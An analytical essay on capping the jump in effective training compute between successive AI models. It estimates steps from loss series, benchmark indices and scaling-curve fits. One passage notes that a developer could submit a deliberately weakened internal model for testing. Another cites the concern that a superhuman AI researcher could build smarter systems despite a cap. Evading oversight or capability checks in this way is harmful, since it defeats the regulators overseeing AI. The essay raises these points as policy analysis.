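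GPT-3 to GPT-4 is the largest step in the table. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. It has never disclosed the same for GPT-4. Reports that leaked in 2023 described about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which gives $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. They also described 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at about a third of their rated speed, which gives about the same. Epoch AI's estimate is $2.1 \times 10^{25}$. The agreement is not worth much, since the inputs to both calculations leaked together. The models came out 2.79 years apart, so the step is

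$$\frac{2.1 \times 10^{25}}{3.15 \times 10^{23}} \times 3^{2.79} \approx 67 \times 21 \approx 1{,}400$$

GPT-3's training recipe would have needed about $4.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to match GPT-4, if it could have run at that scale. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable, because large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory.

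The estimated step depends heavily on the assumed rate. The 95% interval in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues runs from 1.8× to 6.3× a year, which gives a step of about 340 to 11,000. Patel and Han's experiments imply a rate near the low end. They found that gains from data and gains from models hardly interact, so the two multiply to 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year, which gives a step of about 390. Using release dates also overstates the step a little, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent months testing it. Counting improvements only up to that month cuts the central estimate to about 750.

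The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have exceeded even a cap of 10 if algorithms had not improved, because raw training compute grew by a factor of 67. With algorithmic progress included, the estimated step is 750. Covering it in permitted steps would have taken a series of at least four models under a cap of 10, six under a cap of 4, or eleven under a cap of 2, counting both GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI trained at least one model in between, GPT-3.5, which it finished in early 2022. Epoch AI roughly estimates that model's training compute at $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which divides the step into one of about 53 and another of about 14, both still above a cap of 10.

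Whether the Llama steps meet a cap of 10 depends more on how fast recipes were improving. If recipes improved by 10× a year instead of 3×, the step from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 405B would be 11, which is over the cap. But the two models came out three months apart and probably had very similar recipes, so the true step was likely near the raw compute ratio of 6. The step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 would have met the cap only if recipes were improving by less than about 1.5× a year. An average rate of improvement is enough to tell whether the very large steps and the backward step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 meet the cap. For steps near the cap, a regulator would need the developer's own measurements.

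### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's series, which Pachocki published on 22 November, gives the loss of 13 base models (models before post-training) on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On average (geometric mean), GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the later model about 47%.

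METR analysed the series two days later. Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out the most advanced model in the chart, which was internal and unreleased. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper line is also based on less than ten months of models.

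Even a rate of 0.022 a year makes progress between 2023 and 2025 look steadier than it was. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the first line falls from 2022 to early 2026, so the loss of later models must have stayed nearly flat on average. Mowshowitz reads the chart the same way, seeing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.2 Pro to 11 December 2025, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for 33 months after GPT-4.

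At 3× a year, recipes should have become about 20 times as efficient in those 33 months. This does not show up in loss, partly because OpenAI kept reusing a base model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 as an example of two models with roughly the same loss, though o3 was much more capable. If two models share a base model, the step between them measured by loss is exactly 1.

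Developers can also use a better training recipe to make a model cheaper to run instead of more accurate. Patel and Han write that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text as would be optimal for their size, which saves compute when the models are run but raises the loss. The table's effective steps from GPT-4 onwards assume that efficiency improved steadily and that all of the improvement went into performance, so they are probably too high if effective compute is measured by loss.

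### From a drop in loss to a step

Converting a drop in loss into a step in effective compute requires the floor and the exponent of the reference curve. OpenAI must have fitted curves of this kind, since it forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code from much smaller runs. Outsiders have neither number, and they couldn't get them from the plot against training FLOP that Raschka asked for, because it would combine models trained with different recipes.

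Take the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 of the 2026 model. The floor must lie below 0.76, and presumably well below it, as Pachocki expects OpenAI's models to reach 0.68 to 0.7. Different assumptions give the following steps:

| Assumed floor | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.10 | Exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 1,100 | 33 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 560,000 | 750 | 82 |

Depending on the floor and exponent, the same two losses could mean a step that meets a cap of 4 or one of more than half a million. Some combinations in the table are implausible, though. With a floor of 0 and an exponent of 0.15, for example, the earlier drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would be a step of 1.8, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that raw compute alone rose about eightfold.

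That earlier drop can serve to calibrate the curve. If $s_1$ is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, $s_2$ the step from GPT-4 to the 2026 model, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the matching ratios of reducible losses, then on a single curve

$$\ln s_2 = \ln s_1 \times \frac{\ln r_2}{\ln r_1}$$

The exponent has dropped out. With the estimate of 14 for $s_1$, only the floor is left to assume:

| Assumed floor | Implied exponent | Step from 0.91 to 0.76 | Step from 0.76 to 0.69 |
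|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 280 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0.055 | 550 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.087 | 2,000 | 750 |

The range for the drop from GPT-4 has narrowed to a factor of seven, but it depends heavily on the estimate of 14. If better recipes had contributed nothing between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, $s_1$ would be 8 and the range would be 85 to 400. The growth rate since GPT-4 gives some support for figures of this size. At 3× a year, the multiplier is about 40, and if the 2026 model also used 5 to 20 times GPT-4's raw compute, the step would be 200 to 800. But all of these figures come from extending the curve of a 2022 recipe by a factor of a hundred or more, well beyond the one order of magnitude that seemed defensible for a cap.

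The floor will matter more from now on because, as loss approaches it, a given drop removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. In the last column, the fall to 0.69, in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, is a step of 21 with the lowest assumed floor and 750 with the highest.

Estimates based on small drops in loss are much less sensitive to the choice of floor. If GPT-5.2's loss was 0.89, or 0.02 below GPT-4's, the step on the calibrated curves is 2.0, 2.1 or 2.2, depending on the floor. That step would have met a cap of 4 and narrowly broken a cap of 2. The compute and release dates gave a step of 86 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 0.8 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or about 70 in total. A regulator who relied on the industry's average rate would have blocked a series of models that had barely improved by the measure in the rule.

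The calibrated curves also show how quickly OpenAI would have used up a cap. With a floor of 0.4, a model with a loss of 0.85 could improve by this much before its successor broke each cap:

| Cap | Permitted drop in loss | Time at 0.022 a year | Time at 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 9 months | 1.3 months |
| 4 | 0.033 | 18 months | 2.6 months |
| 10 | 0.054 | 29 months | 4.1 months |

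The other two floors change the last figure only to 3.5 or 4.6 months.

Whether OpenAI's 2026 models would have met the caps depends on how many pretraining runs lay between them. Nearly all of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 seems to have come after GPT-5.2. A single step of 280 to 2,000 times the effective compute would have exceeded every cap. Three equal steps would have been 6.5 to 13 times each, which might or might not have met a cap of 10. Five equal steps would have been 3.1 to 4.6 times each, well below a cap of 10 but close to a cap of 4. The internal model would count too, because the cap applies to training whether or not the company releases the result.

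Whether a model meets a cap can also depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-5.5 was therefore a step of about 1 from GPT-4.5, which would meet any cap, but a much larger step from the more recent GPT-5.2. A rule could measure from the developer's earlier model with the lowest loss, but GPT-4.5 never had the reasoning training that its successors received, so the company's experience with it would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.5.

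### Disputes over the acceleration

OpenAI measured the losses on a small held-out set of code. This is a limited problem for comparing models, because OpenAI tested them all on the same code. An unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction, and most of that shift would cancel in the differences between models. It would be a larger problem if the code suited recent models in particular, for example because it used software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

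The change of tokenizer at GPT-4o could have hidden some progress. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens on this code and OpenAI did not correct for that, a true loss of 0.88 would appear as 0.907, almost the same as GPT-4's. On the calibrated curve with a floor of 0.4, that would hide a step of about 3. But this error could not have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

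Toby Ord, who suspects an artefact, has also pointed out that the training of recent models focuses more on code, which would exaggerate the fall. Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight models offers some evidence against this, because their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated. But the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets, and OpenAI's series uses a single dataset from a single company, so Ord's objection could still explain part of the fall. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

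In a reply to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) accepts the data but argues that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud's date is close to METR's breakpoint. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so the interval leaves room for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated research and then used computing capacity that was already available. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

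If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's lines. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is almost three times the earlier slope but well under half the later one. If gw is right, the steep fall should also level off once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the cause is lasting, such as AI systems doing more of the research, the steep fall should continue through 2027. A cap would have applied equally in both cases, since it limits the size of the jump regardless of the cause.

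Anthropic's figures give gw some support. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. According to Techkoll, METR added in an update that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That would fit with OpenAI partly catching up after a stall. But a stall at OpenAI would not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, so a backlog probably explains only part of the faster fall.

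The two companies measured loss on different data, so their curves can't be used to tell which company is ahead. This limitation matters less for a cap on steps, which compares each developer's new model only with its own earlier ones. Anthropic's curve would still need its own floor and exponent, and a loss drop of 0.05 might be a much larger or smaller step on that curve than on OpenAI's.

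## How well effective compute tracks capability

A cap on effective compute is meant to limit how much more a new model can do than the last one. If developers calculate effective compute from loss, the cap only partly achieves this, because post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Even when loss does fall, it is hard to say how much capability a tenfold step in effective compute adds.

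### Gains at constant loss

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made large gains this way. When Kaplan published Anthropic's losses, he also published scores on the company's in-house version of the ECI. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. Their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's own index, where o1 and o3 have scores similar to those on Anthropic's version. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

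A model with a lower loss is sometimes less capable. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is clearly lower than o3's, but its capability score, 137, is also lower than o3's. A limit set anywhere between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Training on long attempts at problems makes a model better at planning, checking its work and starting again after a mistake. Loss measures almost none of this improvement, because a base model predicting someone else's text has no chance to work anything out first.

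Developers can also get better results without further training. They can let a model reason for longer before it answers, give it tools such as a search engine, or add scaffolding, which is software that splits a job into parts and feeds the results back to the model. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so a developer could use them after the model had passed a check against the cap.

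Before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring such gains on the same scale as training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is an efficiency multiplier calculated from a benchmark score instead of loss. If a model with an enhancement scores as well as an unenhanced model trained with 5 times as much compute, the enhancement has a gain of 5. They assumed the extra compute would go into pretraining. An enhancement can cost far less than the compute it replaces. They warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as 5 times the compute, because many enhancements help in only one domain. Learning to use a calculator, for example, helps a lot with arithmetic but hardly at all with translation.

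### Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models

Ivanov estimated how quickly gains at constant loss accumulate. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because the weights are public, Ivanov could run each base model and measure its loss, using text from after all the models' training data ended and adjusting for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula:

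$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

Here $\ell$ is the base model's loss and $t$ is the finished model's release date. The coefficient $c$ is how many more points a model scores than one released a year earlier whose base model has the same loss.

Ivanov estimated progress at constant loss at 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Using Epoch AI's method for measuring frontier trends, Ivanov also found that the best open-weight models had gained 13.3 points a year in the era of reasoning models. Progress at constant loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, freezing loss completely would at most halve the pace of AI progress.

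The formula fits well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores, but newer models also tend to have lower losses, which makes the two effects hard to separate with only 19 models. Noise in the loss measurements would make $c$ too high, because the fit would attribute some of the benefit of better base models to the date. When Ivanov varied the method, for example by using models from only one developer, the estimate sometimes changed noticeably, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

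The figure may not apply to the leading companies, and Ivanov does not claim that it does. Developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, but frontier companies can't, so their gains at constant loss may be smaller. On the other hand, all 19 models in the estimate are reasoning models, so it excludes the jump from first adding reasoning training, which was 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1.

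Epoch AI's figures provide a rough check. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the whole frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If reasoning training explains the difference, it accounts for 57% of the frontier's pace, close to Ivanov's figure. But developers probably put less effort into non-reasoning models once they had something better, which would exaggerate the difference.

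In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the frontier's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models improved faster, while Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations. Better pretraining may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration, since its loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026. If nostalgebraist is right, though, a company that has not yet scaled up reinforcement learning could double its pace without any change in its loss.

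Ivanov's data also come from a period when developers were free to improve loss. Under a cap they would put more effort into post-training, which might speed up progress at constant loss unless the base models were the bottleneck. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the cap.

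### Why capability indices did not bend in 2026

OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but capability indices show no such change. In a METR note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose an explanation. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens in a row. Progress in the second can raise benchmark scores even if loss barely changes. The ECI and METR's own capability index reflect both kinds of progress because models can use output tokens flexibly in both, and OpenAI's balance between the two kinds has varied over time. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and it reviews its notes less than its reports.

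A better base model and additional reinforcement learning can raise a benchmark score by the same amount. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 98% of the time, so it completes the task 13% of the time. If a better base model halves the error rate, the success rate rises to 37%. If reinforcement learning instead teaches the original base model to catch and correct half of its mistakes, the success rate also rises to 37%. Only the better base model is likely to have a lower loss.

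Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models fit this account fairly well. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 points a year, while loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 17 points a year, while loss fell by 0.141. The score rose faster in the first period, although nearly all the improvement in loss came in the second.

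The hypothesis explains well why the indices kept rising while OpenAI's loss was flat, but it doesn't by itself explain why they didn't rise faster once loss began to fall. Gains from using many tokens must also have slowed at about the same time, perhaps because OpenAI moved researchers and compute back to pretraining. One way to test this would be to have the models answer without writing out any reasoning. Their scores would then depend mostly on the base model, so they should have risen faster from early 2026. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, gives some reason to expect this, since it found that lower loss improves reasoning without written steps.

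### What a tenfold step buys

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a speculative attempt to translate effective compute into human terms for AI systems that already match top human professionals. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could bring 3 times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, with each copy more able by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured against the spread of ability within a human profession. In a profession of 2 million people, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would move someone from the median, rank 1 million, to about rank 230,000, or from rank 45,000 to about rank 1,400.

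A cap on training would directly limit only the gain in ability. A developer could still run more copies by buying more chips, or speed them up with better software.

The estimate of 1.2 comes partly from exams given to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which is consistent with the estimate of about 14 times from their training compute and release dates. This gives an improvement of roughly one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, though Greenblatt says the estimate has "huge error bars".

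Greenblatt also found gains of about one standard deviation in competitive programming and on a mathematics exam, both from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3. OpenAI said o3 used 10 times as much compute as o1, but a measure based on loss would put the step from o1 to o3 at a factor of about 1. These results support a link between capability and reinforcement learning compute, which a cap based on loss would not restrict.

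Other comparisons suggest larger gains. Greenblatt estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per factor of ten from AlphaGo Zero's progress during training, and 2 to 6 from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans. The human comparison seems a weak guide to language models, but the range matters when choosing a cap, because at 5 standard deviations a single permitted tenfold step could take a model from the median of a large profession to the level of its best member.

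The ECI can also be used to estimate how much capability a step adds. In the 2025 study by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute raised the scores of Meta's LLaMA models by the equivalent of about 9 ECI points, with a range of 6 to 11 across individual LLaMA families. At 9 points per tenfold increase, a step of 2 would add about 3 points and a step of 4 about 5. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year at constant loss would be equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute every year. A developer that released one model a year and used all of a cap of 10 would therefore gain about 9 points that the cap accounted for and another 7 that it did not.

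These are averages over many tasks, and particular abilities are much harder to predict. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But when OpenAI published its chart of the loss at which various abilities had appeared, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented, in a post reproduced by Mowshowitz, that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at what loss.

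Different tests can also show different rates of progress. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress accelerated on three of them around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress there stayed steady, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A regulator concerned about one dangerous ability, such as hacking, would have to test for it directly, even if every step from one model to the next complied with the cap.

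### Matching models on benchmarks

A developer could estimate effective compute from benchmark scores instead of loss. It would post-train each model in the reference ladder, plot the models' scores against their compute, and find the compute at which the old recipe would match the new model's score. This applies Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain to the whole recipe. The estimate includes gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and from tools and scaffolding if the tests allow them.

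The estimated size of OpenAI's past steps depends heavily on whether it is based on loss or benchmarks. The table measures each model against GPT-4o. The steps by loss use the calibrated curve with a floor of 0.4. The steps by index use the LLaMA conversion, and the ranges in brackets come from its lowest and highest slopes.

| Model | Loss | Index score | Step by loss | Step by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
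| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 1.0 | 57 (30–280) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 1.1 | 310 (120–3,000) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.8 | 14 (9–38) |

All three models would meet a cap of 4 when measured by loss, and GPT-4.5 is the largest step. GPT-4.5 is the smallest step when measured by the index, and the other two exceed a cap of 10 even at the low end of their ranges. The index is the more sensible measure if the cap is meant to avoid sudden jumps in capability.

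The sizes of the steps by index are much less certain than their order. The sizes are based on twelve LLaMA models, none of which had reasoning training. The conversion becomes almost meaningless over larger gaps in score. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, which is 49.4 points above GPT-4o. That gap converts to a step of about 390,000, or anywhere from 50,000 to 66 million depending on the slope. Developers could do better by using their own latest recipe, including its post-training, as the reference. But they would have trouble building the ladder, because small models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and reinforcement learning seems to work poorly on them.

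A benchmark score also depends on the conditions of the test. A model may do much better with an hour to reason than with a minute, so a rule would have to specify the time, the tools and the number of attempts. Kaplan's own comparison was uneven. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. The score is also available only after post-training. Pachocki sees an advantage in using loss because a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

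Kaplan argues that developers have less incentive to distort a capability index than to distort loss. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it look worse, whereas lowering an index score means either selling a worse product or lying about the results. This argument is weaker for models a company keeps for internal use, because the company could submit a deliberately weakened version for testing without losing customers.

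A more fundamental objection to capability indices is that their units have no fixed meaning. Epoch AI's method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(S - D)}}$$

where $S$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If $\alpha$ is 1, raising the score from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, and so does raising it from 88% to 95%. That equality comes from the choice of curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well and space the models differently, while leaving their order mostly the same. The set of benchmarks matters too, because people keep designing new ones to separate the models of the day.

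This objection is serious for a rule that limits the step in index points, because a permitted gain of 5 points might be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. It also weakens the argument based on the absence of a bend in 2026, since an uneven scale could hide an acceleration. It affects Ivanov's 52% less, because that figure compares two rates over much the same range of scores, so the unevenness should partly cancel.

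Matching models on benchmarks mostly avoids the problem of uneven units in the index. The developer only has to find the compute at which the old recipe's score equals the new model's, and stretching or squeezing the index doesn't change that point because both scores move together. The step is then a ratio of FLOP, which is a well-defined unit. Uneven units become a problem again if the developer has to extrapolate the score beyond the largest model in the ladder, as the LLaMA conversion does.

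Equal ratios don't necessarily correspond to equal gains in capability, even when the units are clear. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Effective compute may be just as uneven, so a regulator that found a tenfold step harmless for one generation of models could not assume the same for the next.

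## Error bars compared with the size of a cap

A cap is enforceable only if the error in measuring a step is small compared with the step the cap permits. The error depends mostly on whether an outsider measures the step using an average rate of progress or a developer measures it using a reference curve.

Steps are ratios, so their errors are easiest to express as factors. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 and the measured step is 4, the true step lies between 2.7 and 6 about two times in three.

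### An outsider's estimate

Suppose a developer releases a successor one year after its last model and trains it with twice the raw FLOP. At the doubling time of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues estimated (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), the step is

$$2 \times 2^{12/8.4} \approx 5.4$$

and the two ends of the interval give 12.7 and 3.6. The successor breaks a cap of 2 anywhere in that range. It probably breaks a cap of 4 and probably keeps to a cap of 10, but on a rough reading of the interval, each of these verdicts has about an 8% chance of being wrong. Other published rates leave more doubt:

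| Rate of progress | Step | Range | Caps the range settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), chosen formula | 5.4 | 3.6–12.7 | 2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), ten best formulas | 5.8 | 3.2–512 | 2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), capability scores | 12 | 2–100 | None |

The last row uses the range of 1× to 50× a year from Ho, Denain and colleagues. All three rows also assume that the outsider knows the ratio of raw compute exactly. If that ratio may be off by a factor of 1.4, the first range widens to roughly 2.5 to 16.

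Even these ranges are too narrow for judging a single developer, because they describe the average rate of a whole field, and individual developers vary around that average. Ho and colleagues tested their formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The mean squared error was 0.0486, or a typical error of 0.22. In their fit, extra compute lowers loss so slowly that reducing a loss of 3 by 0.22 would take at least six times as much compute. Some of the error comes from inconsistent test conditions in the published results, which would matter less for two models from one company. Still, an outsider who relies on the average rate could easily be wrong about a particular step by a factor of two or more.

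The range is narrower when the two models come out close together, but it overstates the method's precision. For a gap of three months and the same doubling of FLOP, the step is 2.6, with a range of 2.3 to 3.2. This range is narrow only because the calculation assumes that the developer improved at the field's average rate during those three months.

### From an error in loss to an error in effective compute

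A developer with a reference curve calculates effective compute from the model's loss. Taking logarithms of the formula for $E$ gives

$$\ln E = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\ln A - \ln (L - L_\infty)\right]$$

and differentiating with respect to the loss gives

$$\frac{\delta E}{E} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\delta L}{L - L_\infty}$$

The error in the loss is thus divided by two small numbers, the exponent and the reducible loss. In the worked example, the exponent is 0.15 and the new model's reducible loss is about 0.21, so an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts effective compute by about 31%. This approximation is slightly off for an error of this size, and effective compute actually comes out 38% too high if the measured loss is 0.01 too low, or 26% too low if it is 0.01 too high.

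An outsider reading losses off a chart can expect an error of about 0.01. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the losses of 245 models from the colours of the dots in a published figure, and the 256 shades on the figure's colour scale limited the accuracy to roughly 0.01. A developer can measure the losses of its own models much more accurately. But the same error matters more as models improve. Once the reducible loss has halved to 0.106, an error of 0.01 shifts effective compute by 63%.

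For a step, the errors in both models and in the curve all count:

$$\frac{\delta S}{S} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\frac{\delta L_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{old}}} - \frac{\delta L_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{new}}} + \left(\frac{1}{R_{\text{new}}} - \frac{1}{R_{\text{old}}}\right)\delta L_\infty\right] - \ln S \cdot \frac{\delta \alpha}{\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the step and $R$ is a model's reducible loss. The last two terms, which come from the floor and the exponent, shrink towards zero as the step gets smaller, but the terms from the losses do not. A developer measuring a small step therefore needs very accurate losses but only a fairly crude curve. The curve matters more for a large step.

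If the floor is 1.60 instead of 1.70 and the exponent stays at 0.15, the step of 10 in the worked example falls to about 5. But errors in the floor and the exponent partly offset each other, because a curve fitted with the lower floor also has a smaller exponent, which raises the step to the 7.8 found earlier.

### How accurately researchers fit scaling curves

The best-documented case is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same formula to 240 of the runs they had recovered from the figure, and got noticeably different numbers:

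| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Exponent for text | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Combined exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |

On the second curve, raising compute from $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP, a step of 10, lowers the loss from 2.032 to 1.960. With the first curve's floor and exponent, the same two losses give a step of 4.7.

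This gap comes from a mistake in the original fit, which one of its lead authors confirmed, rather than from ordinary random error. The team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. The mistake also made the error bars far too small. For the exponent that governs how to divide extra compute between parameters and text, the paper reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted the data again and found an interval more than forty times as wide. The original paper's practical advice on balancing parameters and text still held. But a published correction took two years, even though the result was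 one of the most widely used in the field, and a developer's private ladder would get much less scrutiny.

Fits can also differ without anyone making a mistake. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 47 million to a billion parameters and fitted two formulas to the same results. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 1.42, with a standard error of 0.25. The other formula, which lets the benefit of more text depend on the size of the model, gave 1.03, with a standard error of 0.09. The second formula better predicted the losses of a held-out model with 1.7 billion parameters, with a typical error of 0.0056, compared with 0.0174 for the Chinchilla formula. In the worked example, loss errors of those sizes would shift effective compute by 18% and 55%.

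The difference between floors of 1.42 and 1.03 has little effect on the size of a single step. If the second curve gives a step of 10 from $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, the first gives between 10 and 12 for the same losses, depending on which published coefficients one uses. The curve with the higher floor is also steeper, and close to the data the two differences nearly cancel.

They stop cancelling when a developer extrapolates much further. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard fitting method to four ladders of real training runs, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of the spread came from poor fitting, since the standard method missed the best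 possible fit by 2% to 180%. But better fitting does not always solve the problem. On artificial data, two curves both within 1% of the best fit differed by a factor of 75.

These figures are worst cases. The search looked for the most extreme curves rather than the most likely ones, and Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the artificial data to be ambiguous. A distance of 300 times is also far more than a cap would require if the regulator renews the reference with each model. The usual method worked very well on one of the four ladders, which came from Delphi, an open set of models from the Marin project. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the project published a forecast of the final loss before a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP, based on experiments that used 300 times less compute, and was within 0.2%. In the worked example, 0.2% of the loss is 0.004, which would shift effective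 compute by about 12%. This one success suggests that the most extreme curves are unlikely to be right, though it doesn't establish how often such forecasts succeed.

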